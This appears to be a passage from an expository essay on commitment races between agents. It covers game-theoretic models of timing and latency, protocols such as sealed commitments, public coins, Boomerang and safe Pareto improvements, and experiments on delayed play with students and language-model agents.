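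*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, disputes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, would be under time pressure to commit. According to the post, the agent only has to commit before it looks at the other agent's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for others to simulate. The post argues that neither deadline is urgent, so the agent can think for as long as it needs, commit, and only then look.

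The two agents' demands may still overlap, so the post proposes a rule to limit the damage. If each agent demands 51% of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose six points in total over a two-point overlap. Without the extra penalty, an agent could demand 70% without losing anything by it, in the hope that the other had asked for only 30%.

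The rule works much less well when the overlap is large. It leaves each agent with 20% if both demand 60%, and with nothing if both demand two-thirds. The post predicts that superintelligent agents will choose nearly compatible demands, but this assumes away much of the problem.

Its author soon had doubts about the argument. While deciding what to commit to, an agent might imagine the other accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author also found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its rule and yield to any rival that had committed irrevocably without knowing of the exception. Agents could then gain by committing in ignorance, which restarts the race, even though the exception seems harmless because it could not have encouraged the rival. The author still thought the rule could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

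Even without these flaws, the objection applies only to agents that can choose when to look and when to commit. A program bidding for an item that sells in the next second has at most a second to decide, and it may be unable to avoid seeing rivals' bids.

The danger also depends on how firmly a commitment binds. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a commitment as a way to leave the other party the last clear chance to prevent disaster. If one driver speeds up so much that stopping is impossible, and the other driver knows it, the other has to yield. If both do this, neither can prevent a crash. In another of his examples, union leaders convince their members that the company can pay $2, so the leaders cannot accept less. If management has committed itself to paying no more than $1.60, the result is a strike.

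When agents can back down at a cost, incompatible commitments need not be permanent. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models this case and finds that players either agree at once or enter a conflict in which they make incompatible demands, wait, and then settle through costly concessions. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies a possible remedy, in which players make binding agreements before the game that leave all of them better off however they then play it.

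### Decision speed and the chance of a crash

To see how speed affects a race to commit, suppose two agents play Chicken over a network. Each independently picks a moment within a window of length $T$, with every moment equally likely. At that moment, the agent insists unless it has already seen the other insist, in which case it yields. News of a move takes time $d$ to arrive, so if the agents pick moments less than $d$ apart, both insist and they crash.

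To find the probability of a crash, plot A's moment along one side of a square and B's along the other, with each side of length $T$. The pairs of moments at least $d$ apart fill two right-angled triangles in opposite corners, whose shorter sides have length $T-d$. Together they cover an area of $(T-d)^2$ out of $T^2$. The probability of a crash is therefore

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right)^2.$$

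The table uses the earlier Chicken payoffs: 4 for insisting alone, 1 for yielding to an agent that insists, and 0 for a crash.

| Decision window $T$ | Latency $d$ | Crash probability | Each agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ms | 50 ms | 10% | 2.26 |
| 500 ms | 50 ms | 19% | 2.03 |
| 200 ms | 50 ms | 44% | 1.41 |
| 100 ms | 50 ms | 75% | 0.63 |
| 100 ms | 5 ms | 10% | 2.26 |

Faster decisions without faster observation raise the risk of a crash. If latency stays at 50 ms, shortening the decision window from 1,000 ms to 100 ms raises the crash probability from 10% to 75%. If latency also falls by a factor of ten, the probability does not change, because it depends only on the ratio of latency to window length, $d/T$.

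In the mixed equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the agents crash a quarter of the time and each has an expected payoff of 2. The race causes more crashes than this once $d/T$ exceeds about 0.13. Each agent's expected payoff in the race falls below 2 at a lower ratio, about 0.11, because the agents never both yield and so never get 3 each.

A crash is unlikely when only one agent is fast. If A spreads its choice over 100 ms and B over 1,000 ms, with latency at 50 ms, they crash about 9% of the time. The risk is much greater when both are fast, but each has a reason to speed up. Against a rival that spreads its choice over 1,000 ms, an agent can raise its expected payoff from 2.26 to 3.8 by insisting immediately, which lowers the rival's to 0.95. If both insist immediately, they are certain to crash. This is the same trap as in Kokotajlo's argument, where each agent gains by committing earlier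 but all of them lose if everyone does.

The formula assumes that the agents choose their moments independently and uniformly at random, that news always arrives with the same delay, that an agent always yields when it sees the other insist, and that neither can take back its own move. If both agents react to the same event, such as a sudden price change, they may move at nearly the same time and so crash more often than the formula predicts. $d$ also has to include any time the agents take to react once the news arrives. If this adds 20 ms to a latency of 50 ms, the crash probability in a 1,000 ms window rises from 10% to 14%.

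### Fear of surprise attack

In Chicken, an agent that sees its rival insist does best to yield. Early action carries a different danger in games where the best reply to an attack is to attack as well. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could be driven to attack merely by their fears about each other's fears. In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears the same of him.

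Schelling illustrates the problem with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither would attack if it were sure the other would wait. Schelling then supposes that a player who means to wait attacks anyway with probability $P$, perhaps by mistake or out of irrationality. If B means to wait, A expects $0.5(1-P)$ from attacking and $(1-P)-0.5P$ from waiting, so waiting is better as long as $P$ is below 0.5. More generally, if a successful surprise attack gives the attacker a payoff of $h$ and the victim $-h$, waiting is better as long as $P$ is below $1-h$.

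Schelling expected mutual fear to multiply small risks, but found that it does not do so gradually when both players know the risks and choose their best move. If neither player's $P$ exceeds the limit, both choose to wait, and the only danger is the original risk of an unintended attack. If either player's $P$ exceeds it, both attack. For example, if B has an 80% chance of attacking irrationally, A attacks in self-defence. B foresees this and attacks too, even if A had only a 20% chance of attacking irrationally.

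Having the players take turns does not remove the problem. If each turn carries a 5% chance of an irrational attack, the chance of at least one such attack over 14 turns is 51%. If the accumulated risk is too high, the player who moves first attacks immediately.

Fear can build gradually if the players adjust how readily they react. Schelling gives the example of a warning system that can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. A side that grows more afraid of attack may make its system more sensitive, which causes more false alarms and makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and may make its own system more sensitive. Depending on the numbers, this feedback either settles down or keeps growing. A similar loop could arise between automated network defences that counterattack on suspicion, if each lowered its threshold in response to the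 other's false alarms.

Speed affects the chance of surprise. If an attack achieves surprise with probability $Q$, the limit on $P$ becomes $1-Qh$. With the payoffs above, the limit is 0.5 when surprise is certain and 0.8 when it is 40% likely. Faster attacks that leave less time for warning therefore make peace more fragile, even for the side that gains the faster weapon. Schelling concluded that a side can benefit from visibly weakening its own ability to surprise the other, or even from paying to improve the other's warning system.

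### When each side wants to commit second

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a race in which each side would rather commit second. The players in their model are firms developing a dangerous technology, such as advanced AI, rather than AI agents. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. Further development risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm can stop, but it cannot start again, and the risk disappears only when both have stopped. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did, but neither wants to stop first and fall behind.

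If both firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends before the technology passes a definite limit. Beyond that limit, further progress would be too risky even for a firm that expected its rival to stand still. A firm that stops at the limit knows its rival will see this and stop too.

Delays in observation can break this arrangement, because a firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If the delay is short enough, and payoffs meet some further conditions, the firms stop in every equilibrium. They may still go past the limit while each waits for the other to stop first, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

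Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be an irrational firm that never stops. They use a version of the model with a constant disaster risk, in which firms would do best to stop together immediately. The result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With intermediate trust, rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever. Both are equilibria, because stopping is worthwhile only if a rational rival is expected to stop at the same time.
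- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival is otherwise too likely to keep going. There is then an upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever, and that limit falls as trust rises.

Faster observation always reduced the risk in the collision example, but here it has two opposing effects. It helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will notice and stop sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by continuing to race until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If both firms are tempted to wait for confirmation, they can no longer rely on stopping together.

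Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example in which continued development would bring disaster after one unit of time on average, and each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average, rational firms can still stop together. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, stopping first can be worthwhile, so racing forever is no longer certain. Even with almost instant monitoring, their upper limit on the chance that two rational firms never stop is about 30% at this level of trust. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real firms.

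## Game theory: protocols that could stop a race

A protocol can remove the advantage of committing first by hiding commitments until it is too late for anyone to respond to them, or by choosing who goes first some other way than by a race. It can also make a clash less harmful without stopping the race.

### Sealed commitments

In a sealed commitment, each agent fixes its choice in hidden form before a deadline and reveals it afterwards. Computers can do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. Suppose A and B play the earlier game of Chicken, in which each chooses to insist or yield. A writes "insist" followed by a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the code. Without the random number, B could hash "insist" and "yield" and see which code matched A's.

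B publishes a code in the same way. After the deadline, each agent reveals its text, and the other hashes that text to check that it matches the published code. A cannot switch to "yield" then, because it would have to find a different text with the same code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that the agents could also write private notes and turn them face up at the same time.

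If a protocol prevents each agent from responding to the other's move, moving faster gives no advantage. Such a protocol suits matching pennies, where an agent that visibly moves first always loses. It also suits competition between firms over how much to produce, where neither firm makes a profit if both try to lead.

In Chicken, sealing only restores the simultaneous game, in which the agents crash a quarter of the time and each have an expected payoff of 2. In the earlier collision example, this would help the agents that decided within 100 ms, which crashed 75% of the time, but hurt those that decided within 1,000 ms, which crashed only 10% of the time. Sealing can also do harm in the Stag Hunt, because a hunter can no longer show that it has gone after the stag.

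An agent may also refuse to reveal its choice. If the rules treat an unopened choice as "yield", both agents can seal "insist" and decide later whether to open it. Opening it then means insisting and keeping it closed means yielding, so they are back in Chicken, with a race to open first. Treating an unopened choice as "insist" also fails, because an agent that sealed "yield" and sees that the other has yielded can keep its own choice closed and get 4 instead of 3.

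Under either rule, an agent gains at most 1 by refusing to reveal its move. If each agent puts down a deposit of more than 1 that it loses if it doesn't reveal, revealing is always better. The sealed game then works as intended, but crashes still happen, since two agents that both sealed "insist" now have to carry it out. Deposits are also only a partial solution, because the agents may have nothing to put down that is worth as much as the dispute, and an agent whose connection fails loses its deposit as if it had cheated.

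Sealing also doesn't stop an agent from binding itself outside the protocol. Before the deadline, A could publish a program that always seals "insist" and that A cannot change. B would read it and yield. A could even use the seal itself to move first, by sending B its text and random number early. B can then check them against the published code and see that A can't back out.

### A public coin

Agents can avoid crashes in Chicken altogether by using a coin flip that both can see to decide who yields. On heads, A yields and B insists, and on tails they do the reverse. Each agent gets 4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2.5.

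Obeying the coin is an equilibrium. An agent told to yield expects the other to insist, so it gets 1 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. An agent told to insist expects the other to yield, so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. Nobody has to punish disobedience, as long as each agent expects the other to obey.

Two agents without a coin they both trust can use sealed commitments to decide fairly which one yields. Each seals a 0 or a 1 and then reveals it. If the digits match, A yields, and otherwise B yields. The result is fair as long as at least one agent picked its digit at random and the other could not learn that digit before sealing its own. The agent that reveals last learns the result first and may want to withhold its digit if it has lost. Requiring any agent that withholds its digit to yield removes this temptation without a deposit, because the loser has to yield anyway.

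It may be harder to get the agents to accept a coin flip. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* points out that each player in Chicken may expect the other to give way. With the payoffs used here, an agent that thinks the other will give way with a probability above 5/8 expects more than 2.5 from insisting, so it rejects the coin flip. Both agents may be this confident, although at least one must be wrong. An agent may also pretend to be this confident to get better terms.

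A shared coin flip helps when a game has several equilibria and the agents disagree about which one to play. It doesn't help in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and in matching pennies it would reveal one agent's move to the other.

### Agreed and rotating turns

A fixed turn order also prevents crashes in Chicken, but it gives the leader 4 and the follower 1 every time. If the agents meet repeatedly, they can take turns leading and average 2.5 each over an even number of rounds. The agent that leads first still has a small advantage if the game might end after any round. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, that agent averages about 2.58 per round and the other about 2.42. The gap can be much larger if the stakes vary and one agent happens to lead in the rounds with the highest stakes.

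Rotation does not suit every game. The table compares the average payoff per agent per round under sealed moves and under a rotating leader, for the examples in earlier sections.

| Game | Sealed moves | Rotating leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2 | 2.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, each round played as if it were the only one | 1 | 1 |
| One-sided temptation | 20 | 30 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 |
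| Quantity competition | 16 | 13.5 |
| Price competition | 32 | 32.6 |

In the game of one-sided temptation, the tempted agent should always go first, but rotation puts the other agent first half the time. Rotation also costs both firms money when they compete on quantity, and it helps them at buyers' expense when they compete on price.

The protocol's operator must also reject any reply that comes too soon for the follower to have seen the leader's move. Even then, a follower that has visibly committed itself to insisting is in effect the leader.

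### Boomerang

An agent could try to avoid a clash by adding an escape clause to its commitment. For example, it could demand 60% of a resource unless it finds that the other agent has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, points out that a rival that knew of this clause could make a high demand and count on the first agent to back down. Both agents may therefore prefer to commit without the clause.

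Boomerang is a proposed protocol that gives the escape clause only to the agent that committed later. It requires a shared registry, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. It has three main rules:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, such as one minute, and can become binding only when that period ends, at its "freeze time". No agent can shorten the period, since that would start a race to freeze first.
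2. Before the freeze time, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or revert its commitment, and it reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early gains the power to revert the commitment.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment freezes earlier.

Letting agents revert leaked decisions fixes one weakness of ordinary sealing. If A shows B early that it has decided to keep its commitment to insist, B can cancel that commitment.

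Suppose A publishes a commitment to insist at 1 second, and B does the same at 2 seconds, before hearing about A's. In an ordinary race they would crash. Under Boomerang, the commitments don't freeze until 61 and 62 seconds, so both agents have time to learn that A was first. B can seal the decision "revert if A keeps its commitment". This is never worse for B than keeping its commitment unconditionally. If A keeps its commitment, B gets 1 instead of 0, and if A reverts, B gets 4 either way. A can expect B to reason like this, so A keeps its commitment and B yields.

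The agents could do better still, because their payoffs total 6 when both yield but only 5 when one insists. A fourth rule lets the later agent, B, allow the decision of the earlier agent, A, to depend on B's. B could offer to yield and pay A 1.5 if A yields too. A would then get 4.5 instead of 4, and B would get 1.5 instead of 1. But A can reject the offer and hold out for more, and if it does so close to the freeze time, B may not have time to make another.

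Agents still race under Boomerang, because the first to publish gets 4 and the second gets 1. The race now happens at entry, where a near tie no longer causes a crash, but the agents can still waste resources trying to enter first. Suppose they are equally likely to be first, so each expects 2.5, and a faster connection costs 1. If only A buys one, A is sure to be first and ends with 3. If both buy one, they are again equally likely to be first, and each expects 1.5.

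The registry could reduce this waste by treating all commitments published within the same minute as tied and ordering them at random. Being a few milliseconds faster would then rarely matter, which is also the idea behind batch auctions in financial markets.

Agents could still get around the rules. A could announce that it will keep its commitment and hire a trusted intermediary to seal that decision with a random number that A never sees. B will believe the announcement if it knows the intermediary is reliable, but nobody can prove that the decision leaked. An agent that enters second may also refuse to back down to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol is also useless when agents have to act within a second or two.

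### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to a game that are certain to leave every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. The agents do not need to agree on what split is fair, the disagreement that led to war in Kokotajlo's example.

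Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about players in order to compare two games without predicting the outcome of either. The first is that players never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other players do, and that removing such an option does not change how they play. The second is that players play games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a Chicken game in which every payoff is doubled and then raised by 4. The payoffs used here, 0, 1, 3 and 4, would become 4, 6, 10 and 12. An agent that would have insisted in the original game should also insist in the new one, so both agents are better off whichever outcome they reach.

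#### A worked example

Suppose A and B play Chicken over the terms of a contract. During the talks, A can also copy B's confidential data, and B can screen every message, which limits the copying but slows the talks for both. These choices add the following amounts to their Chicken payoffs, A's first:

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A copies** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **A does not copy** | −0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

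A gains 0.5 by copying whatever B does. B expects this and screens, so by default they get the ordinary Chicken payoffs.

The simplest remedy is disarmament, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's term for a commitment not to take certain actions. If A makes a binding promise not to copy, B does better by not screening. Each agent's payoff is then 0.5 higher in every outcome. The agents insist and yield as before, so they crash just as often, but each now gets 0.5 from a crash instead of 0.

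The agents can do better with a token game. Each agent seals the word "insist" or "yield", and they reveal the words together. The words have no effect by themselves, but the agents have agreed in advance how to act on them. In every case, A does not copy and B does not screen. The payoffs below are averages over the coin toss.

| Words revealed | What the agents then do | Payoffs | Default payoffs |
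|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yield" | Both yield | 3.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |
| A "insist", B "yield" | A coin decides whether both yield or A insists alone | 4, 2.5 | 4, 1 |
| A "yield", B "insist" | A coin decides whether both yield or B insists alone | 2.5, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Both "insist" | A coin decides whether both yield or both insist | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each new payoff is half the default payoff plus 2, so the token game has the same structure as the original. The agents should therefore choose words the way they would have chosen moves. If they follow the mixed equilibrium, the chance of a real crash falls from 1/4 to 1/8 and each agent's expected payoff rises from 2 to 3.

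They could also agree to yield, with no copying or screening, and get 3.5 each. But an agent that expected to get 4 by being the only one to insist would refuse, whereas it would still get 4 in the token game.

#### Agents that act for others

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original example, two countries want the same desert, and each delegates the decision to a representative. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a war, and each gets a payoff of −3. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were that war. The representatives would then be as cautious as before, but a clash would give each country a payoff of 1 instead of −3.

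Each country's instructions have to be visible, binding and conditional on the other's. Otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. Each country also has to be sure that the other's representative really treats a harmless clash as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that this takes a good deal of insight into how the representative makes decisions, which may be impossible to get if the representative is a person. Disarmament and token games need only promises that others can check afterwards.

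*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes renegotiation for programs that can read each other's code. Each program first computes what the two would do by default. If that would be a wasteful clash, they switch to an outcome better for both.

#### Where safe improvements exist

The plain Chicken game has no SPI based on a token game, even if the agents can pay each other. When both yield, they get 3 each, for the highest possible total of 6. The token version of that outcome must therefore also give each exactly 3, because any more for one would mean less for the other. To keep the structure of the game, all payoffs have to be stretched or squeezed around that 3. Squeezing them lowers the 4, and stretching them lowers the 0 and the 1, so either change leaves an agent worse off in some outcome.

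*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* avoids this problem by adding an outside bettor. Both agents commit to yielding in reality, whatever the token result. They also sell the bettor a claim that pays 6 minus the combined payoff of the token result: 6 if both choose "insist", 1 if only one does, and nothing if both choose "yield". Payments between the agents then leave each with its token payoff plus half the sale price.

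If the bettor expects the mixed equilibrium, the claim is worth 2, so each agent gets 1 from the sale and expects 3 in total instead of 2, and they never crash. This works only if the bettor can't influence how the agents play and the agents don't learn the sale price until afterwards. The agents must also make no other commitments before the sale, since an agent could raise the price by committing to insist.

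*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* also examined 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine options per player, to find out how often SPIs exist. In 7.5% of the games, the players could safely agree on a single outcome. Token games raised this to 9%, and token games with payments raised it to 46%. But with payments, only one player could gain in 33% of all games, and both could gain in just 13%. In most of that 13%, the players preferred different SPIs, so they would have to bargain over which one to adopt.

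Oesterheld and Conitzer respond to this last problem by noting that an agent can accept whichever SPI the other proposes, since it won't lose by doing so. But real disputes do not have random payoffs, and no agents played these games, so the experiments do not test the assumption that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. That assumption could fail for an AI agent that reacts to a game's description as well as its payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that coordination may itself change the rewards. In the story behind Chicken, a driver wins admiration for taking a grave risk, and an agreement that removes the risk may also remove the admiration.

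### Conditions for a protocol to hold

Agents have to adopt a protocol before they make other commitments. Once A has visibly committed to insisting, it can expect a payoff of 4 and has no reason to accept a coin flip with an expected payoff of 2.5. Agents are also more likely to accept a neutral rule while they do not know which of them it will favour.

Timing also matters for SPIs because an agent may demand more once conflict harms it less. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses this problem for surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something harmless, so that rivals threaten that instead of what its owner values. If the agent fixes its demands before adopting the goal, it has less reason to avoid demanding too much, because it knows that future threats will target something it does not yet care about. Adopting the goal first gives it a reason to be careful. Its rivals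 may refuse to take part unless they can see that the arrangement does not encourage higher demands.

The protocol also has to limit commitments made outside it. An agent that expects 2.5 from a public coin toss can get 4 by committing before the toss to insist, provided the other agent sees this and yields. Deterring this takes a penalty that lowers the agent's payoff by more than 1.5. Someone has to impose the penalty, and if doing so lowers the enforcer's own payoff, each agent would rather leave it to the others. A registry like Boomerang's also has trouble limiting outside commitments, since it can govern only those that agents choose to register.

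Finally, the agents need to verify each other's moves. Checking afterwards is enough if a breach can then lead to a court penalty or the loss of a deposit or reputation. A public coin or a token game leaves a record that anyone can compare with what the agents did. Checking an agent's code in advance can support more elaborate agreements, but transparency can also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes. If agents can read each other's code before agreeing on a protocol, they may have even more reason to race.

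## Experiments on delay and turn order

Researchers can test the effect of timing by keeping a game's payoffs fixed and changing only the delay or the turn order. Any difference in behaviour that is too large to be chance must come from that change. But these experiments cannot show how often real agents face such games. They also cannot show whether agents would race to move first, because the researchers decide who moves first.

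### Reaction speed in people

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paid pairs of students to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. A minute of mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and a player who cooperated while the other defected earned nothing. Defecting against a cooperator earned 14 or 18 points a minute, and mutual defection earned each player 4 or 8, depending on the game.

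The students played under one of three timing rules. In continuous play, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's switches within 50 milliseconds. Under the second rule, the minute was divided into eight blocks, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each block, so their choices within a block were simultaneous. Under the third, they didn't see each other's choices until the minute was over, and only their final choice counted. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after some practice.

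| Payoff for exploiting, payoff for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight blocks | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18, 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14, 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18, 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of blocks from 2 to 60, using the payoffs of 18 and 4. Players never sustained cooperation with two or four blocks. Cooperation rose steadily as the blocks got shorter, and with one-second blocks it was close to the level in continuous play.

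Fast reactions make defection unprofitable. In continuous play, the median player responded to a defection after 0.62 seconds. With payoffs of 18 and 4, a defector gains 8 points a minute until the other player responds, or 0.08 points in 0.62 seconds, and then loses 6 points a minute for as long as both defect. With eight blocks, the other player cannot respond until at least one whole block has passed, and the defector gains 1 point in that block.

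Standard game theory nevertheless predicts that both players will defect from the start. Each knows when the game ends, so defecting just before the end is safe. The other player can foresee this and defect slightly earlier, and repeating this reasoning moves the first defection back to the start of the game. Friedman and Oprea explain the students' cooperation by assuming that people do not mind missing a small gain. Let $x$ be the payoff for exploiting, $y$ the payoff for mutual defection, and $\tau$ the reaction lag as a fraction of the game. A player who plans to cooperate until the end unless the other defects first loses at most $(x+y-10)\tau$ compared with the best possible timing. With payoffs of 18 and 4, the maximum loss is 0.12 points in continuous play but 1.5 points with eight blocks.

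With some further assumptions about when players stop cooperating, the median share of time in cooperation is

$$c = 1-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,x}{10-y}\,\tau,$$

or zero if this is negative. For payoffs of 18 and 4, the formula gives 96% in continuous play and 47% with eight blocks, close to the 89% and 50% that Friedman and Oprea observed. The game has other equilibria, so the formula may not hold for other players. An AI agent that pursued even the smallest gain might defect early however fast its opponent could react.

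Large differences in speed could also undermine cooperation. One student defected for a moment and returned to cooperation before the other player could react. This earned the student a fraction of a cent, and the student repeated it many times until the other player defected too. A program that acts within milliseconds could do the same to a slower opponent much more often.

Outsiders may be harmed when fast reactions help players cooperate. Friedman and Oprea cite a computerised fare system from the early 1990s that let airlines change prices quickly and monitor their rivals. According to the US Department of Justice, airlines used the system to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

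### Moving first when nobody can see the move

The order of moves can affect how people play even when the first move is unseen and so counts as simultaneous. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) describes a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues on the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make matching choices but disagree about which match is better. When the players chose simultaneously, their choices settled into the mixed equilibrium, in which they often fail to match. When one player chose first, unseen by the other, both tended to make the choice that the first player preferred. Knowing the order was enough for them to agree on who should give way. Researchers call this virtual observability, because the players act as if the first move were visible.

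Capra and colleagues tested whether order also matters in games with only one equilibrium. In their version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 4 and 8. Both get the lower of the two claims, and if the claims differ, the player who claimed less gets 1 more and the player who claimed more gets 1 less. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4, although both would do better if they both claimed 8.

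Each of 108 participants played once with simultaneous claims and once with one player claiming first, unseen by the other. First movers claimed 5.57 on average and second movers 6.14. Among first movers, 37% made the lowest claim, 4, which leaves both players worse off if both make it, compared with 15% of second movers and 26% of players in the simultaneous game. But the average claim across both players was almost the same in the ordered game (5.86) as in the simultaneous game (5.94), so the order did not clearly make the pair more or less cooperative.

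First movers made low claims, the opposite of what one theory of virtual observability predicts. Under that theory, a first mover who acts as if the second mover can see the claim should expect to be undercut whatever happens, and should therefore claim 8. Capra and colleagues suggest that moving first may make people think harder about the game. The evidence for this is modest, because a difference as large as that between 37% and 26% would occur by chance about 8% of the time if order had no effect.

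Order had no detectable effect in a second game, where an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, who decides how much to return. Investors sent 1.94 of their 4 units when they moved first and 1.98 when they moved second. Capra and colleagues suggest that concern for fairness may outweigh the effect of order in such games. Order can influence people even when the first move is hidden, but its effect depends on the game. These experiments did not test whether language models respond to unseen first moves in the same way.

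### Language models with delayed moves

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) adapted the 60-second Prisoner's Dilemma for language models. Pairs of agents running GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 chose once a second whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other received 0. Each choice took effect and became visible to the other agent after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents knew about the delay, and their only instruction was to maximise their own reward.

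Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay for both models. It fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds.

To see when defection pays, suppose that an agent responds to a defection by defecting for the rest of the game. Let $H$ be the time left when the first defection takes effect, and $L$ the other agent's reaction lag, which here is roughly the delay. The defector gets 5 per second for $L$ seconds and 1 per second after that, compared with 3 per second if both keep cooperating. Defecting therefore pays if

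$$5L+(H-L)>3H, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad L>\frac{H}{2}.$$

If its opponent retaliates permanently, an agent gains by defecting only if the lag is more than half the time left. With a 5-second lag, that is the last 10 seconds of the game. An approaching deadline makes defection more attractive, just as a longer lag does, which is one reason deadlines matter in crises.

The table compares this calculation with the language models' behaviour. It also applies the formula from the student experiment, with the payoffs rescaled to match.

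| Delay | Defecting pays during the last | Cooperation under Friedman and Oprea's formula | Language models' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 10 s | 71% | Well below the no-delay level |
| 10 s | 20 s | 41% | Well below the no-delay level |
| 15 s | 30 s | 12% | Partly recovered |
| 20 s | 40 s | 0% | Partly recovered |

Neither calculation explains the recovery, because the incentive to defect keeps growing with the delay. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to how the agents retaliated. The agents mostly copied each other's last move, but they were also assigned maximally agreeable personalities and often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. At moderate delays, a defection could set off a chain of retaliation. These chains were less common at long delays because each reply took so long.

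Nishimoto and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simple simulated agent that usually copied its opponent and, when it didn't, defected more often as the delay grew. The agent reproduced the pattern only with certain settings, so the simulation shows that their explanation is possible but not that it is correct.

Two features of the experiment may also have contributed to the recovery. The agents saw only the last 15 seconds of history. At delays of 15 and 20 seconds, an agent's own defection had dropped out of that history by the time it saw the other's retaliation, so it may have reacted differently. Nishimoto and colleagues measured cooperation only over the final 20 seconds. With a 20-second delay, the agents had chosen the measured moves between 20 and 40 seconds into the game, when the end may still have seemed far away.

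Delay can also cause an agent to misjudge its opponent. In one game, a 5-second delay kept an agent's opponent from retaliating right away. The agent wrote that the lack of retaliation showed patience and a willingness to cooperate, and it then chose to defect.

The experiment included only ten games per model at each delay, and all the agents had the same unusual personality, which was very agreeable, very neurotic and not at all conscientious. Both agents in a game always had the same delay, so the experiment did not test whether a faster agent would exploit a slower one. Nishimoto and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers that players can sustain cooperation despite delayed observations if they wait long enough before responding. Players therefore don't always have to retaliate as fast as possible to keep an opponent cooperating.

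### Deadlock when agents share resources

The dining philosophers problem is a standard way to study deadlock in computer systems. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If each picks up the fork on the left and waits for the one on the right, nobody ever eats. Computer programs can deadlock in the same way if each locks one file and waits for a file that another program has locked.

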